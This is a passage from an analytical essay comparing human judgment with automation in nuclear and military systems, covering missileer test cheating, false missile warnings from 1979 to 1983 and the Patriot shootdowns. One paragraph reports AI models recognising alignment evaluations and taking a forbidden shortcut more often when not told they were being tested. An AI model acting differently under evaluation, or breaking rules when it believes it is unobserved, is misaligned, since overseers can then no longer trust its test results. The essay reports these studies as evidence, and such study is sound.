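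Malmstrom was probably not the only base where officers helped one another with the tests, though it may well have been the worst. Most likely, the incentives made cheating attractive, tolerance made it seem normal, and four officers made it efficient by using their phones.

Fujii-Takamoto objects that the investigators put too much blame on the current leaders and too little on the decades of neglect that official panels had already blamed for Minot. Lowther also stresses the neglect. Crews drove for up to three hours in worn-out vehicles to reach musty launch centres. This neglect helps explain why nobody in one group of 15 trainees wanted to be a missileer. It explains less well why officers would cheat to turn a 95 into a 100, since bored and neglected people might be expected to settle for a pass.

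### What the Air Force changed

The Air Force first addressed the motive for cheating. It stopped recording scores on the monthly tests and gave only a pass or a fail, so officers had nothing to gain from a perfect result. It also stopped individual wings from writing the tests. Air & Space Forces Magazine describes a standard question bank covering up to 500 things a crew member must know. If every officer can study the same bank openly, leaked questions give much less of an advantage.

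Within a year the Air Force had replaced the monthly written tests with an extra simulator session, in which crews could make mistakes without losing their qualification. The change should produce better training and better information about human error, because people are more willing to attempt what they are bad at when mistakes aren't penalized. For formal evaluations, Wilson planned to copy the aircrews' system, with a 17-month cycle that combined written tests, emergencies in a simulator and observation on the job.

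The Air Force also shifted $160 million to the missile force, bought 95 trucks and funded 1,102 new posts in Wilson's command, more than 700 of them for the missile force. New officers would spend three years on alert and then three as instructors or evaluators, which would give the average trainer far more experience.

Lowther returned to the three missile wings a year after the scandal, interviewed more than 50 people and found a "stark contrast". By then the Air Force had carried out or was carrying out 98 percent of the recommendations from a review that drew on the crews themselves. That figure measures how much the Air Force did, not whether officers had become more honest. Lowther had also served on the investigation team, so he was assessing the response to problems he had helped identify. He later co-wrote the proposal for an American Dead Hand. Some of the experienced officers he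 met worried that a new commander or Air Force secretary would move the money elsewhere. Fujii-Takamoto was similarly concerned in 2016 that improvements would stall with each change of leadership.

Pass-or-fail grading also has a limit, because commanders still have to choose whom to promote. If they base that choice on another number, such as simulator results, officers will have a reason to improve it by whatever means they can.

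### Where the incentives would go

Automation could have stopped this method of cheating cheaply. A computer could have given each officer a different selection of questions, and software could have flagged officers who made the same unusual errors. But James said that if the Air Force had cared only about the cheating, it could have put more supervisors in the classrooms "and be done with it." Better test software, like more supervisors, would not have removed the officers' need for perfect scores.

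An advocate might go further and propose automating the launch officers' work, so that a machine would receive an order, authenticate it and start the launch. Whether or not such a machine is desirable, it would end cheating by launch officers, along with the career pressure to share test answers, because it would replace them.

Automation would shift the incentive to cheat to other people. Maintainers would certify that the machine was in working order, testers would report how often it failed, and contractors would want the Air Force to accept it and pay them. If leaders demanded zero defects from these people, they would have the same reason as the Malmstrom officers to produce perfect results. A tester might rerun a failed trial until it passed, or leave out an awkward case. A maintainer might record a software fault as a loose cable. They wouldn't need bad character to do this if their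 careers depended on a number and their bosses didn't ask how it was produced. A false software test could also matter more than a launch officer's cheating, because it would misstate the reliability of every launch centre that uses the software rather than the ability of one person.

Software is easier to retest than people are. An outside team can run an identical copy thousands of times without warning anyone, which is impossible with a missile crew. However, the Air Force would benefit from this only if the outside team did not depend on the contractor or the programme office for its next job.

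### A false baseline

For two years, an unknown share of the monthly test scores at Malmstrom were false. This makes those scores an unreliable baseline for comparing a launch crew with a machine, even though they were frequent and numerical and covered every officer.

Within days of discovering the cheating, the Air Force gave its launch officers a new test without notice. According to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *ICBM Force Retakes Nuclear Proficiency Exam*, 472 officers took it and 95.6 percent passed, which a Pentagon spokesman called in line with historical averages. This is good evidence that most officers knew the material and that the old pass rate was roughly right for the force as a whole. It is weaker evidence about Malmstrom, whose officers made up less than half of the total. Even with the new results, nobody can tell which of the perfect scores from 2012 were earned honestly.

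Cheating made the officers look more reliable than they were. Suppose, as an invented example, that honest officers get 5 questions in 100 wrong and a third of a wing scores 100 percent by cheating. The wing's recorded error rate would fall from 5 in 100 to about 3.3. The true effect was probably smaller, since many of those involved did not cheat every month. Correcting the baseline would slightly help the case for automation, but it would also weaken any claim to have measured the improvement from automation.

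Even honest scores would have been a baseline only for answering written questions, which is just part of a launch officer's work. At the January briefing a reporter asked what the test was for, if officers could cheat on it so widely with no effect on the mission. James replied that the retest had shown they knew their jobs. But crews told investigators that the tests had little to do with how well they performed in the launch centre, and Malmstrom had failed an inspection because of errors in an exercise while its officers were getting perfect scores.

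Test results for AI models can mislead in a related way, because many models now recognise when someone is testing them. The UK AI Security Institute examined a pre-release version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 and reported in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (December 2026) that the model considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation in 96 percent of cases. Such awareness can change behaviour. In one test environment described in peralice's *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (2026), another Anthropic model took a forbidden shortcut in 34 percent of runs, but in only 7 percent when the instructions mentioned that the test measured behaviour. As at Malmstrom, a good score may show little more than how the subject acts under examination, but the motive and the direction of the effect differ. The officers wanted promotion and cheated to raise their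 scores, whereas Hsu and Arnesen's *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness* (2026) found that six models did worse in safety tests than in comparable real work, and that telling a model it was under evaluation made no significant difference. The Air Force could get a fairly honest result by retesting its officers without notice, but this may not work on a model, because it may recognise the second test too.

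## False missile warnings from 1979 to 1983

The officers at Malmstrom were waiting for an order that would probably have followed a warning of incoming missiles. Between 1979 and 1983, American and Soviet warning systems reported several attacks that were not happening, and each time people concluded that the report was false. These incidents are the best evidence that people are not the weak part of nuclear operations, although people also caused or prolonged some of them.

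### From the sensor to the command post

The North American Aerospace Defense Command (NORAD), which the United States and Canada run jointly from Colorado, was the centre of the US warning chain. *Recent False Alerts from the Nation's Missile Attack Warning System* (Hart and Goldwater, 1980), a report by two senators who investigated the alarms, describes how the chain worked.

U.S. missile warning relied on two kinds of sensor. Infrared satellites detected the heat of a missile's engine shortly after launch. Ground radars then tracked the missile, within minutes if it came from a submarine near the coast and several minutes later if it came from the Soviet Union. Checking one kind of sensor against the other is called *dual phenomenology*. It works because the same false signal seldom appears on both. In 1960 a radar in Greenland picked up echoes from the moon and reported a missile attack,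 but the moon does not give off the infrared signal of a rocket engine. Waiting for the second sensor, however, takes up part of the missile's flight time, which is about 30 minutes for a land-based missile and can be much less for one launched from a submarine.

NORAD's computers analysed the data and sent the results to three other command posts: Strategic Air Command (SAC) in Nebraska, the National Military Command Center in the Pentagon, and a reserve centre at Fort Ritchie, Maryland. The satellites and the newer Pave Paws coastal radars also sent their data straight to all four posts. Duty officers outside NORAD therefore had two displays for a submarine attack, one direct from the sensors and one from NORAD. They received data from the other radars only through NORAD.

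### Three levels of conference

When something looked suspicious, the duty officers at the four posts held a *missile display conference* to compare what they had. If NORAD's commander thought there might be a threat, a *threat assessment conference* brought in more senior people, such as the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, and began steps to protect the forces. The last level, a *missile attack conference*, included the president. Hart and Goldwater give these figures:

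| Conference | 1979 | January to June 1980 |
|---|---|---|
| Missile display, routine | 1,544 | 2,159 |
| Missile display, to evaluate a possible threat to North America | 78 | 69 |
| Threat assessment | 2 | 2 |
| Missile attack | 0 | 0 |

In the first half of 1980, officers held about twelve routine conferences a day. All of them resulted from something physical that a sensor had detected or from a change to the sensors. The satellites had to be sensitive enough not to miss a launch, so they also reacted to other sources of heat. False messages from the computers were a separate problem. NORAD thought these occurred two or three times a year, but nobody had kept records before June 1980, so there was no reliable baseline for how often the computers failed in this way.

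The four threat assessment conferences had different causes:

- On 3 October 1979 a radar mistook a rocket body that was falling out of orbit for a missile.
- On 9 November 1979 simulated attack data appeared on NORAD's live displays.
- On 15 March 1980 the Soviet Union launched four submarine missiles from the Kuril Islands as training. According to Odom (1980), in *Threat Assessment Conference Call on Missile Warning*, the area that one of them might reach included Alaska, Canada and the tip of Oregon.
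- On 3 June 1980 a faulty chip put false numbers into NORAD's messages.

In June 1978, William Odom, a military assistant at the White House, reported a similar call caused by a computer error in a radar system. He wrote in *Daily Report Item* that it was the third such call that year (Odom, 1978).

Odom was also on the line in October 1979, and in *SIOP Changes and Tactical Warning* (Odom, 1979) he describes hearing NORAD repeat that it had "high confidence" in the system, which was predicting an impact 150 nautical miles off the Oregon coast. Technically, the Pentagon duty officer should have called in the defence secretary and the president's national security adviser. The officer considered it but held back, because no second radar had confirmed the track and the predicted moment of impact was passing. Departing from the rules was good judgment here, unlike at Minot, where it let six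 warheads through. A machine that followed the rules exactly would have escalated the alert. A rule requiring confirmation from a second radar would also have worked, but someone would have had to write it beforehand.

If an automatic rule had replaced the officers in the 147 evaluations of possible threats and wrongly escalated a hypothetical 1 percent of them, it would have produced about one and a half false escalations in 18 months. The harm would depend on what the rule controlled. People called four threat assessment conferences in the same period, none of them over a real attack, so the rule might have done better at that level. At the top level, it would have brought in the president once or twice without cause, which the officers never did. If it controlled missiles, even one false escalation could have been a catastrophe. At the same rate of alarms, keeping the chance of any false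 escalation in ten years below 10 percent would require an error rate below about one in 9,300.

The officers' error-free record at the top level doesn't prove that they were more reliable than the imaginary rule. With a 1 percent error rate, the rule would have had about a 23 percent chance of completing all 147 evaluations without an error.

### A simulated attack on live displays

On 9 November 1979 NORAD's display showed a mass attack, including more than 200 missiles launched from submarines. NORAD's staff could not tell at first that the attack was false, so they began the alert procedures. Within a minute, however, officers at SAC and the Pentagon had noticed things that did not fit a real attack. The satellites and radars were working normally and had detected nothing. Defence Secretary Harold Brown wrote an explanation for President Carter, and *NORAD False Alarm* (Odom, 1979) recommended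 passing it on.

Brown says the threat assessment conference dismissed the warning in less than six minutes, while the Air Force Historical Foundation's *November 9, 1979* gives eight. In the meantime, ten fighters took off, as did the aircraft from which the president was supposed to command a nuclear war, though the president was not aboard. Accounts also disagree about the missile force. PBS's *False Alarms in the Nuclear Age* reports that Minuteman launch crews received preliminary warnings, while Brown told Carter that nobody had ordered any nuclear forces to higher alert.

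NORAD was testing its new computer system with software that simulated a Soviet attack when the simulated data somehow crossed into the regular warning display. The usual account, which newspapers printed after Pentagon briefings, is that someone loaded a training tape into the wrong computer. The National Security Archive's *The 3 A.M. Phone Call* (2012) calls this a distortion. In a letter of March 1980, which the National Security Archive has published, NORAD's commander reported that months of testing had failed to reproduce the fault. He left open whether the cause was human error, computer error or both, so the best-known case of human error in missile warning may have been partly or entirely a computer error.

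The latent condition is much clearer than the immediate cause. NORAD was testing software on the system it relied on to detect a real attack. Its officials had seen the problem and asked for a separate test computer, but were told there was no money. They got the money after the alarm, and the separate test centre cost $16 million, according to *NORAD's Missile Warning System* (1981), a report by GAO, Congress's audit agency.

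Brown assured Carter in November that the error could not recur, because a new rule barred anyone from connecting the test computer to the main system without warning everyone concerned. Less than four months later, test data entered the live system as real data twice in two days. Memos in the Joint Chiefs of Staff's *NORAD False Events* (1980) attribute the first incident, on 5 March, to the computer at a new radar site, which treated a simulated target as real. They attribute the second, on 6 March, to an operator at a satellite station in Australia who put a switch in the wrong position. One memo suggests that the operator made a mistake, and another that the operator had received a wrong instruction.

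Both errors were harmless because the staff knew that tests were under way. For the second, everyone involved had received 72 hours' notice of the test. The precautions made that error very easy to recognise, although Brown had promised they would prevent it.

### Twos in place of zeros

NORAD constantly sent messages to the other command posts to check that the lines were working. These messages had the same format as a real attack warning, but with zeros where the numbers of missiles would go. Investigators later concluded that in the spring of 1980 a 46-cent chip began randomly replacing some of the zeros with 2s.

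The faulty chip was in a device that turned NORAD's finished analysis into messages, so it corrupted the messages but not the analysis. NORAD's own display received its data by a different route and showed no attack. The staff there could not see what they were sending to everyone else.

The first sign came on 28 May, when SAC's display showed 2,020 missiles for six seconds and Fort Ritchie's showed 9,000. Nobody raised an alert, though NORAD began to investigate. The Department of Defense's *False Missile Alert* (1980) and the Senate report describe what happened in the early hours of 3 June:

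1. SAC's display showed two submarine missiles and, 18 seconds later, 200. SAC telephoned NORAD, which had no sign of a launch.
2. Within two minutes SAC ordered its bomber and tanker crews to their aircraft to start the engines. The display cleared, and the crews shut the engines down but stayed aboard.
3. Six minutes after the first false display, SAC's screen showed 2,020 land-based missiles.
4. After twelve minutes the Pentagon's display showed 200 submarine missiles, and the duty officer there called a missile display conference. The display then showed 220 land-based missiles, all of which had supposedly landed already.
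5. The duty officer raised the call to a threat assessment conference, and an airborne command post in the Pacific took off.
6. The conference ended 32 minutes after the first false display. SAC ended its alert a minute later.

Brown reports in *False Missile Alerts* (1980) that officers in the command centres recognised the computer's false alarm within two or three minutes. It is hard to see why they then needed another half-hour to end the incident. Hart and Goldwater say that the Pentagon's duty officer called the higher-level threat assessment conference to end it and make sure everyone knew there was no threat, but such a conference also triggered protective measures. The Pacific command post took off after NORAD had confirmed that there was no attack, and it stayed in the air for several hours.

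SAC's first reaction involved little judgment, because its duty officer had instructions to alert the bombers at any indication of attack. As Brown explained to Carter, the bombers no longer flew on airborne alert, so their crews had to get ready at every warning, however unlikely it seemed. Ending those flights had made the bombers more dependent on warning computers, but it was still worthwhile, because starting an engine on the ground is far safer than flying with hydrogen bombs.

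Soon afterwards, Brzezinski (1980) told Carter in *Missile Warning Incident* that nobody yet knew what had triggered the displays. NORAD's engineers installed software to detect any recurrence. They also ran the computers in the same configuration as on 3 June, hoping the fault would return so that they could find it.

The fault returned on the afternoon of 6 June, and the new software did not immediately identify it. SAC's display showed 2,000 missiles, the Pentagon's 6 and Fort Ritchie's 2,020. SAC again sent its crews to their aircraft. The White House's *Another False Tactical Warning of a Missile Attack* (1980) records that this time the officers did not escalate the incident to a threat assessment conference, although GAO later listed it as one. According to Budura's *3/6 June False Indications* (1980), the missile display conference ended four minutes after the first false display.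 SAC took 17 minutes to end its alert, even though everybody had seen the same fault three days before.

The failure of the new software is some evidence against relying on machines to catch other machines' errors. The software missed the symptoms at first, even though the engineers had already seen them and were trying to reproduce them. However, the engineers had written it in three days without knowing the cause.

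Even the official cause leaves some questions unanswered. In July Brown told Carter that NORAD could not make the suspect chip fail again in tests, and Carter put an exclamation mark beside the sentence. A fault that only turns zeros into 2s also doesn't explain a display of 6 or 9,000 missiles.

Besides addressing the chip, NORAD changed the line-checking message so that it no longer contained any missile numbers. This was the most important repair because it eliminated the hazard. NORAD also added error checks, a display of outgoing messages and an alarm that sounded whenever a real warning went out. Under most conditions, SAC's duty officer now had to compare NORAD's data with the direct sensor data before alerting the bombers. The command posts kept a voice line open to one another. Even so, GAO's *Tactical Warning and Attack Assessment System* (1985) found that the false events had not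 stopped.

### How the officers knew

Air Force staff interviewed by Hart and Goldwater gave three reasons why the command posts had disbelieved the June warnings: the sensors had detected no missiles, the numbers did not follow any pattern that a real attack would produce, and the numbers differed from one command post to another.

The best evidence against a real attack in June 1980 was that the sensors had detected no missiles. SAC's officers could see this only because key sensors were connected directly to the command posts, according to a fact sheet in the National Security Archive's collection. If SAC had received only NORAD's processed figures, its officers would have had to rely on a telephone call. The direct connection gave them information that the error had not affected, whereas the supervisor at Minot who looked into the bay chief's warning found only records that repeated the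 original mistake.

The other two signs depended partly on luck. A single component was sending false numbers to several command posts, but the errors were random, which made them obviously odd. A duty officer can reasonably doubt a report that 220 missiles have already hit the country if he can still reach the Pentagon by telephone. A fault that sent the same believable number to every post would have been much harder to recognise. The November data were closer to that kind of fault because someone had written them to resemble a Soviet attack, and NORAD's own staff did not immediately recognise them as false.

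A simple machine could have made the most important comparison. A rule that marked NORAD's figures as doubtful whenever working sensors showed no launches would have flagged both June alarms without AI, which supports the case for automation. But the rule would have been useful only as an addition to the officers, who also noticed the strange sequence and the disagreement between displays without having been told to expect them.

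Hart and Goldwater also worried about the opposite error, and asked whether the same officers could have dealt with a real attack if stray data had come first. People were good at rejecting false warnings, but the record contains no real attacks, so there is no way to tell from it whether they would have believed a true warning in time.

### Calm nights and convenient culprits

Officials found the incidents reassuring. Brown wrote after the November alarm that the system "places human judgment in a position to override computer mistakes". In June he told Carter there was "no chance" of anyone taking an irretrievable step because of ambiguous computer information.

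Scott Sagan, who regards such failures as normal accidents of complex systems, disagrees. According to the National Security Archive's summary, he argues first that the circumstances were favorable. If Soviet missile tests had taken place at the same time, or if the two countries had been in a serious crisis, nervous officers might have launched the bombers or done something worse.

This seems right, given the officers' reasons for disbelieving the alarm. Their best evidence was that the satellites had detected no launches, and a Soviet test launch would have removed it. Brown put the number of Soviet test launches at 50 to 60 a year, or about one a week, so an overlap with a half-hour alarm was unlikely but plausible. A crisis would have changed how officers read the evidence, because one who expects an attack may decide that a radar showing no missiles is broken or that the enemy has destroyed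 it. Relations were poor in June 1980, six months after the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan, but no confrontation made an attack seem likely that night.

The danger also depended on American plans, because half an hour of confusion matters much less if nobody has to make a decision during it. In 1979 the United States' war plan had a new option to launch missiles while an attack was under way. In a memo published by the National Security Archive (2019), Odom objected that the warning systems were "just not good enough" to show whether American missiles were being attacked.

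Sagan also complains that officials blamed a cheap chip, or a person with the wrong tape, for faults in the organisation. GAO's findings support him, since it attributed the alarms to procedural errors and too few software checks on outgoing warnings. People had chosen to test on the live system and to send line checks in the format of an attack warning, and replacing a chip would have corrected neither decision. The officials did repair much more than they told reporters, building the test centre and redesigning the message. However, it took false alarms to prompt these changes, even though NORAD had already requested the test centre.

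Marshal Shulman, who advised the US secretary of state on Soviet policy, wrote after the November alarm that such alerts were not rare and that the "complacency" about them disturbed him. The Soviet leader, Leonid Brezhnev, had complained privately to Carter that there should be no errors in such matters, but the Soviet system also produced a false warning within four years.

### Stanislav Petrov

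On 26 September 1983 Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov was on duty at the command centre for the Soviet Union's warning satellites. The computer indicated that the United States had launched a Minuteman missile, and then four more. Petrov told his superiors that he thought it was a false alarm. Relations between the two countries were tense because a Soviet fighter had shot down a Korean airliner less than four weeks earlier.

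Physics Today gives three reasons for his decision. He thought a real American attack would involve a barrage of missiles rather than five. He distrusted the satellite system, and the ground radars, which he considered more reliable, showed nothing unusual.

Petrov's first reason, that a real American attack would begin with more than five missiles, was a judgment about strategy that no Soviet sensor could have supplied. It was sensible but not always safe to rely on, since an attacker who knew about it could begin with five. His distrust of the satellites protected him from automation bias but would have been a serious handicap if the warning had been true. The radars gave him a version of dual phenomenology, a check by a second kind of sensor. Because they could detect missiles only after they rose above the horizon, some minutes after launch, the lack of a radar detection meant little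 at first and more as time passed.

Russia Matters' *In the Thick of It* reports that the alarm occurred because the satellite Cosmos 1382 picked up sunlight reflected from the tops of clouds, and that programmers later rewrote the software to filter out such reflections.

Popular accounts probably overstate Petrov's role when they credit him with preventing a nuclear war. He could neither order a launch nor veto one. The computer passed its alarm up the chain of command automatically, and at least three higher levels, ending with the General Staff, would have assessed it. Soviet forces planned mainly to absorb an attack and then retaliate, rather than to launch on a warning. As far as outsiders can reconstruct the procedure, a warning could at most have led to a preliminary command that made a later launch order possible, and the leaders would then have waited for nuclear explosions on Soviet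 soil before giving that order.

Petrov still deserves the praise. The designers of the satellite system were proud that a computer, rather than a person, assessed the signals, and it took courage to tell his superiors that the computer was wrong. Nobody knows how his superiors would have reacted if he had confirmed the warning. But if several other safeguards stood behind him, his case is better evidence for a slow procedure, in which no single warning from a person or a machine can start a war, than for relying on one wise officer.

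### Whether better machines would have prevented the alarms

Advocates of automation have a good reply to all this. They can say that people deserve limited credit for correcting alarms that better sensors and AI would never have raised. The reply works for some of the alarms and fails for others:

| Alarm | What went wrong | Did the sensor system misread something? |
|---|---|---|
| 3 October 1979 | A radar system took a falling rocket body for a missile | Yes |
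| 9 November 1979 | Simulated data reached the live displays | No |
| 15 March 1980 | Real missiles seemed able to reach North America | No, but the predicted path was uncertain |
| 3 and 6 June 1980 | A chip corrupted outgoing messages | No |
| 26 September 1983 | A satellite system took sunlight on clouds for missile launches | Yes |

The October and September alarms were recognition errors, and AI has become very good at recognition. Software trained on years of satellite and radar data might well have identified the rocket body and the sunlit clouds. It could also have prevented some of the thousands of routine conferences without making the sensors less sensitive. In March 1980, faster tracking might have shown sooner where the missile was going.

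The other alarms started in the systems between the sensors and the officers. Better satellites would not have helped in November or June, because the satellite data were correct. Better analysis at NORAD would not have helped in June either, because the chip corrupted the messages after the analysis was complete. AI at the receiving end could have helped by comparing the messages with the direct sensor data, but the much simpler rule could have helped too.

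AI might even have made the November 1979 alarm worse. Developers would have to train a warning system on simulated attacks because there are no real ones to use, and the data that reached NORAD's display were a simulated Soviet attack. A system trained on similar simulations might have classified the data as a real attack with high confidence, unless its designers had also made it check whether the sensors agreed.

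Using AI to summarise the situation for busy officers carries a similar risk. In June 1980, officers could see raw numbers jumping about and displays that contradicted one another. Software that merged everything into one clear assessment could have hidden those contradictions. It might instead have pointed them out, which would have been very useful, but only if its designers had made that a priority.

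Even with better machines, people would still have to judge some alarms. GAO accepted that false launch reports could occur again because "no system can be built to cover all exceptions". Officers in 1980 got plenty of practice from about twelve conferences a day. If AI removed nearly all of these conferences, officers would lose that practice, much as missile technicians may when automatic tests improve. The military could make up for this with realistic drills, but it would have to keep the simulated attacks off the live displays.

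## Ground-collision avoidance and the Patriot missile as tests of automation

In most of the nuclear cases, the machines that might have replaced people are hypothetical. Two systems from conventional forces offer firmer evidence because each took over a task from people and performed it in real operations. A ground-collision avoidance system on the F-16 fighter has saved about a dozen pilots. The Patriot air defence system shot down two friendly aircraft during the 2003 invasion of Iraq, killing three airmen. Both systems ran on conventional software rather than machine learning.

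### Pulling up at the last moment

A pilot can fly an undamaged fighter into the ground by passing out in a hard turn, losing all sense of which way is up, or concentrating too long on a target. Weber (2024), in *Auto GCAS-ACAS-ICAS*, attributes 26 percent of aircraft losses and 75 percent of F-16 pilot deaths to such crashes. The US Air Force began fitting F-16s with the Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS) in September 2014. It works in four steps:

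1. The aircraft's navigation system supplies its position, speed and angle.
2. Software continually predicts the path the aircraft would take if it began an emergency pull-up.
3. The software compares that path with a stored map of ground heights, adding a small safety margin.
4. When any further delay would put the path into the ground, the system rolls the wings level and pulls up at about five times the force of gravity. Then it hands control back to the pilot.

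Fighter pilots often fly low and dive at the ground on purpose. If Auto GCAS intervened earlier than necessary, it would keep interrupting them, and they would probably switch it off. Air Combat Command, which runs the Air Force's fighters, therefore wants the system to activate only when a collision would otherwise happen. The first pilot it saved was in a steep strafing dive, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine, and it pulled the aircraft up a split second before impact. A loud alarm might also have saved that pilot, but it would not have helped the trainee in Thuloweit's *Testers at Edwards meet with Auto GCAS survivor*, who had lost consciousness. The system needs no action from the pilot, but the pilot can override it, as Defence Blog notes.

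The Air Force Research Laboratory's *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance* credits the system with saving 11 aircraft and 12 pilots. Lockheed Martin's *Auto GCAS* puts the total at 12 aircraft and 13 pilots. Lockheed Martin helped develop the system, but its counts are each only one higher and may be more recent.

These counts of successes leave out needless pull-ups and any crashes that the system should have prevented but didn't, so they can't be used to calculate a failure rate. The laboratory also estimates that Auto GCAS is capable of preventing 98 percent of F-16 deaths in crashes of this kind. If so, it could prevent about 74 percent of all F-16 pilot deaths, since these crashes account for 75 percent of them.

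Continued purchases of the system are some indirect evidence that unwanted activations are uncommon, since air forces would be unlikely to keep buying something that often made sudden maneuvers for no reason. The F-35 got the system in 2019, and the US Navy plans to install it on two more types of aircraft, according to Aviation Week's *U.S. Navy Set To Install Auto GCAS For F/A-18E/Fs, EA-18s*. Maariv's *עסקה בעשרות מיליוני דולרים* reports that Israel has signed a contract worth tens of millions of dollars for a system of this kind on its own F-16s.

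### The Tornado

The Patriot's radar tracks aircraft and missiles, and its launchers fire interceptors at them. In semi-automatic mode, a person must authorise the system to fire, while in automatic mode it fires unless a person stops it.

John Hawley, an engineering psychologist, worked on the Patriot for the US Army for more than 35 years. In *Patriot Wars* (2017), he recounts being told by one of the manufacturer's engineers that the rules for its automatic mode were adapted from Safeguard, a system that the United States briefly deployed in the 1970s to shoot down incoming nuclear missiles. Safeguard would have fought at the edge of space in a nuclear war, when a few wasted shots would hardly have mattered, whereas the Patriot works lower down, where there are many friendly aircraft. When the Army first fielded the Patriot, the official guidance was not to use the automatic mode. But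 crews switched it on in the 1991 Gulf War because ballistic missiles arrived too fast for people to handle each step. Hawley thinks the apparent success made the Army complacent.

Shortly before 3 a.m. on 23 March 2003, a British Tornado was descending towards its base in Kuwait. A Patriot crew watching for Iraqi missiles saw a symbol on their screen that meant an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radars, was coming straight at them. They had about one minute to decide. They fired, and the interceptor killed the Tornado's pilot and navigator. The British Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004) identifies several causes:

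- The computer's criteria for an anti-radiation missile covered the many types in use around the world, not just the ones Iraq might have had. A Tornado coming in to land met them.
- The Patriot sent an "identification friend or foe" (IFF) signal, which friendly aircraft answer automatically. The Tornado did not answer, most likely because its IFF equipment had lost power. The cockpit may not have displayed that fault, and the crew did not know about it.
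- Coalition aircraft also used a simpler IFF code, but nobody had loaded it into this battery's equipment.
- The battery's main communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so the crew knew little about the other aircraft in the area.
- The Army had trained Patriot crews to react quickly, fire early and trust the system.

The missing IFF reply was poor evidence of an enemy, because a friendly aircraft with a broken transmitter sends no reply, just like a missile. Minot had a similar weakness, because the only outward sign of nuclear warheads was a missing sheet of paper, which the handlers ignored. The Patriot's software made the opposite error by treating a missing reply as a sign of danger.

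Waiting would probably have saved the Tornado. The British inquiry thought the computer would have reclassified the aircraft as its flight path changed. But a crew that waited while a real anti-radiation missile approached might have died.

It is unclear whether the battery was in automatic mode. The ministry writes that the crew launched the interceptor, which suggests that a person approved the shot, but Hawley's account implies that batteries were generally in automatic mode. The difference may not have mattered much, because a crew with one minute, little outside information and instructions to trust the computer had few grounds for disagreeing with it.

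### The F/A-18

Two days later a Patriot radar locked on to an American F-16. The pilot mistook it for an enemy battery and fired a missile at it, but nobody was hurt.

After the Tornado shootdown, commanders wanted each target checked again before the system fired. They left the Patriots in automatic mode but had the batteries put their launchers on standby, so nothing could fire until someone made the launchers ready. On 2 April, radar interference produced a false track that looked like a ballistic missile. *Machine Failing* (Ding, 2024) explains that such "ghost tracks" could appear when several Patriot radars close together followed the same aircraft.

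The officer directing the batteries gave the order "Bring your launchers to ready." According to Hawley, the officer only wanted to prepare the launchers, and either didn't know or had forgotten that the batteries were in automatic mode. The first launcher to become ready fired an interceptor. Near the end of its flight, the interceptor switched on its seeker to look for the ballistic missile. There was no missile, and the interceptor hit a US Navy F/A-18 returning to its aircraft carrier. The Register (2004) names the pilot who died as Lieutenant Nathan White.

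The human safeguard that the commanders had added to the automatic system made an ordinary order to prepare equivalent to an order to fire. An Army board recommended reprimanding the officer for not stopping the interceptor in flight. Hawley thought this unfair, and it does seem harsh. The officer made an error, but it arose from a latent condition, since the meaning of his order depended on a setting that he had to remember.

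### One flight in 20,000

The Patriot did very well at its main job. A Defense Science Board (2005) task force found that it engaged all nine Iraqi ballistic missiles that threatened the areas it was defending. Eight of the engagements succeeded and the ninth probably did, and none of the missiles caused damage or deaths.

According to the task force, coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties in 30 days, more than 4,000 for every Iraqi missile. The Patriots hit only two of those aircraft, or about one in 20,000 flights. But the system fired on only 11 occasions, so nearly one engagement in five was against a friendly aircraft. (Ding counts three incidents in 12 engagements, apparently by including the F-16.) When almost everything in the sky is friendly, a large share of the targets that even a very accurate classifier labels as hostile will be friendly.

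In 1991 a Patriot failed to intercept an Iraqi Scud missile, which killed 28 American soldiers in their barracks at Dhahran, Saudi Arabia. Ding reports that a timing error in the software had grown during long continuous operation. Specialists knew about the error and had written a fix, but they gave it low priority because they didn't expect crews to run the computer for so long without restarting it. The Patriot has therefore both failed to fire when it should have and fired when it shouldn't have, the two failures in the always-never dilemma.

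### Trust as a matter of training

The shootdowns did not surprise Hawley. In 1992 he had written a paper on the dangers of automated air defence, and a member of the Army's investigating team later told him that it "predicted everything that happened". After the 1991 war, the Army had staffed Patriot with less experienced crews and trained them less. The remaining training relied on rote drills, which worked only for familiar situations, so the crews, much like the software, handled unusual ones poorly.

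In 2004, the general in charge of the Army's air defence school asked how to keep operators alert through "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic". Hawley doubts that anyone can do this. He writes that a poorly trained crew makes an automated system fully automatic in practice, regardless of the rules on human control. Officials could claim to have met those rules with little more than "a warm body" at the controls.

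The Defense Science Board task force wanted operators to have more control over the Patriot. Ding is sceptical that better operators alone would have made much difference, since they had very little time or information to help them overrule the computer. He puts most of the blame on how the Army bought the software. The contractor collected soldiers' views only near the end of development, when changing the design was too expensive. For instance, exercises before the war had shown that the IFF system performed poorly, and the task force was puzzled that nobody had fixed it.

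The two views are compatible if "more control" includes better information and permission to wait, as well as a manual control. The Patriot crew that shot down the Tornado would have been helped by the simpler IFF codes, a link to the wider air picture and permission to hold fire. The crew might then have known something that the computer didn't, as the duty officers did in June 1980 when they compared NORAD's messages with direct sensor data.

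Hawley reports that the Army accepted that the Patriot could be wrong, added checks before firing and taught crews to question its classifications. But as of 2017, training was not much longer, soldiers still moved on before becoming really proficient, and similar errors still occurred in tests when events did not go as planned.

### Bainbridge's ironies

*Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983), a paper mainly about industrial plants, described most of these problems 20 years before the shootdowns. Designers often see the operator as unreliable and try to remove as much of the job as possible. They can automate the parts they understand well, which are usually the easy ones. The operator is left with the parts the designers could not work out how to automate, plus the job of watching the machine.

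This makes the remaining work harder in several ways:

- *Skill.* People lose skills that they don't use. An experienced operator who has spent years watching a machine may be a beginner again when it fails, and a failure calls for more skill than usual.
- *Context.* People who control a process by hand know what it has been doing. Operators of manual plants would arrive 15 to 30 minutes early to get a feel for it. Someone who takes over suddenly has to act before understanding the situation.
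- *Attention.* Experiments had shown that even highly motivated people cannot watch a screen effectively for more than about half an hour if almost nothing happens on it.
- *Judgment.* If a computer makes decisions because it is better at them than people, a person has no good way to tell which of its decisions to reject.

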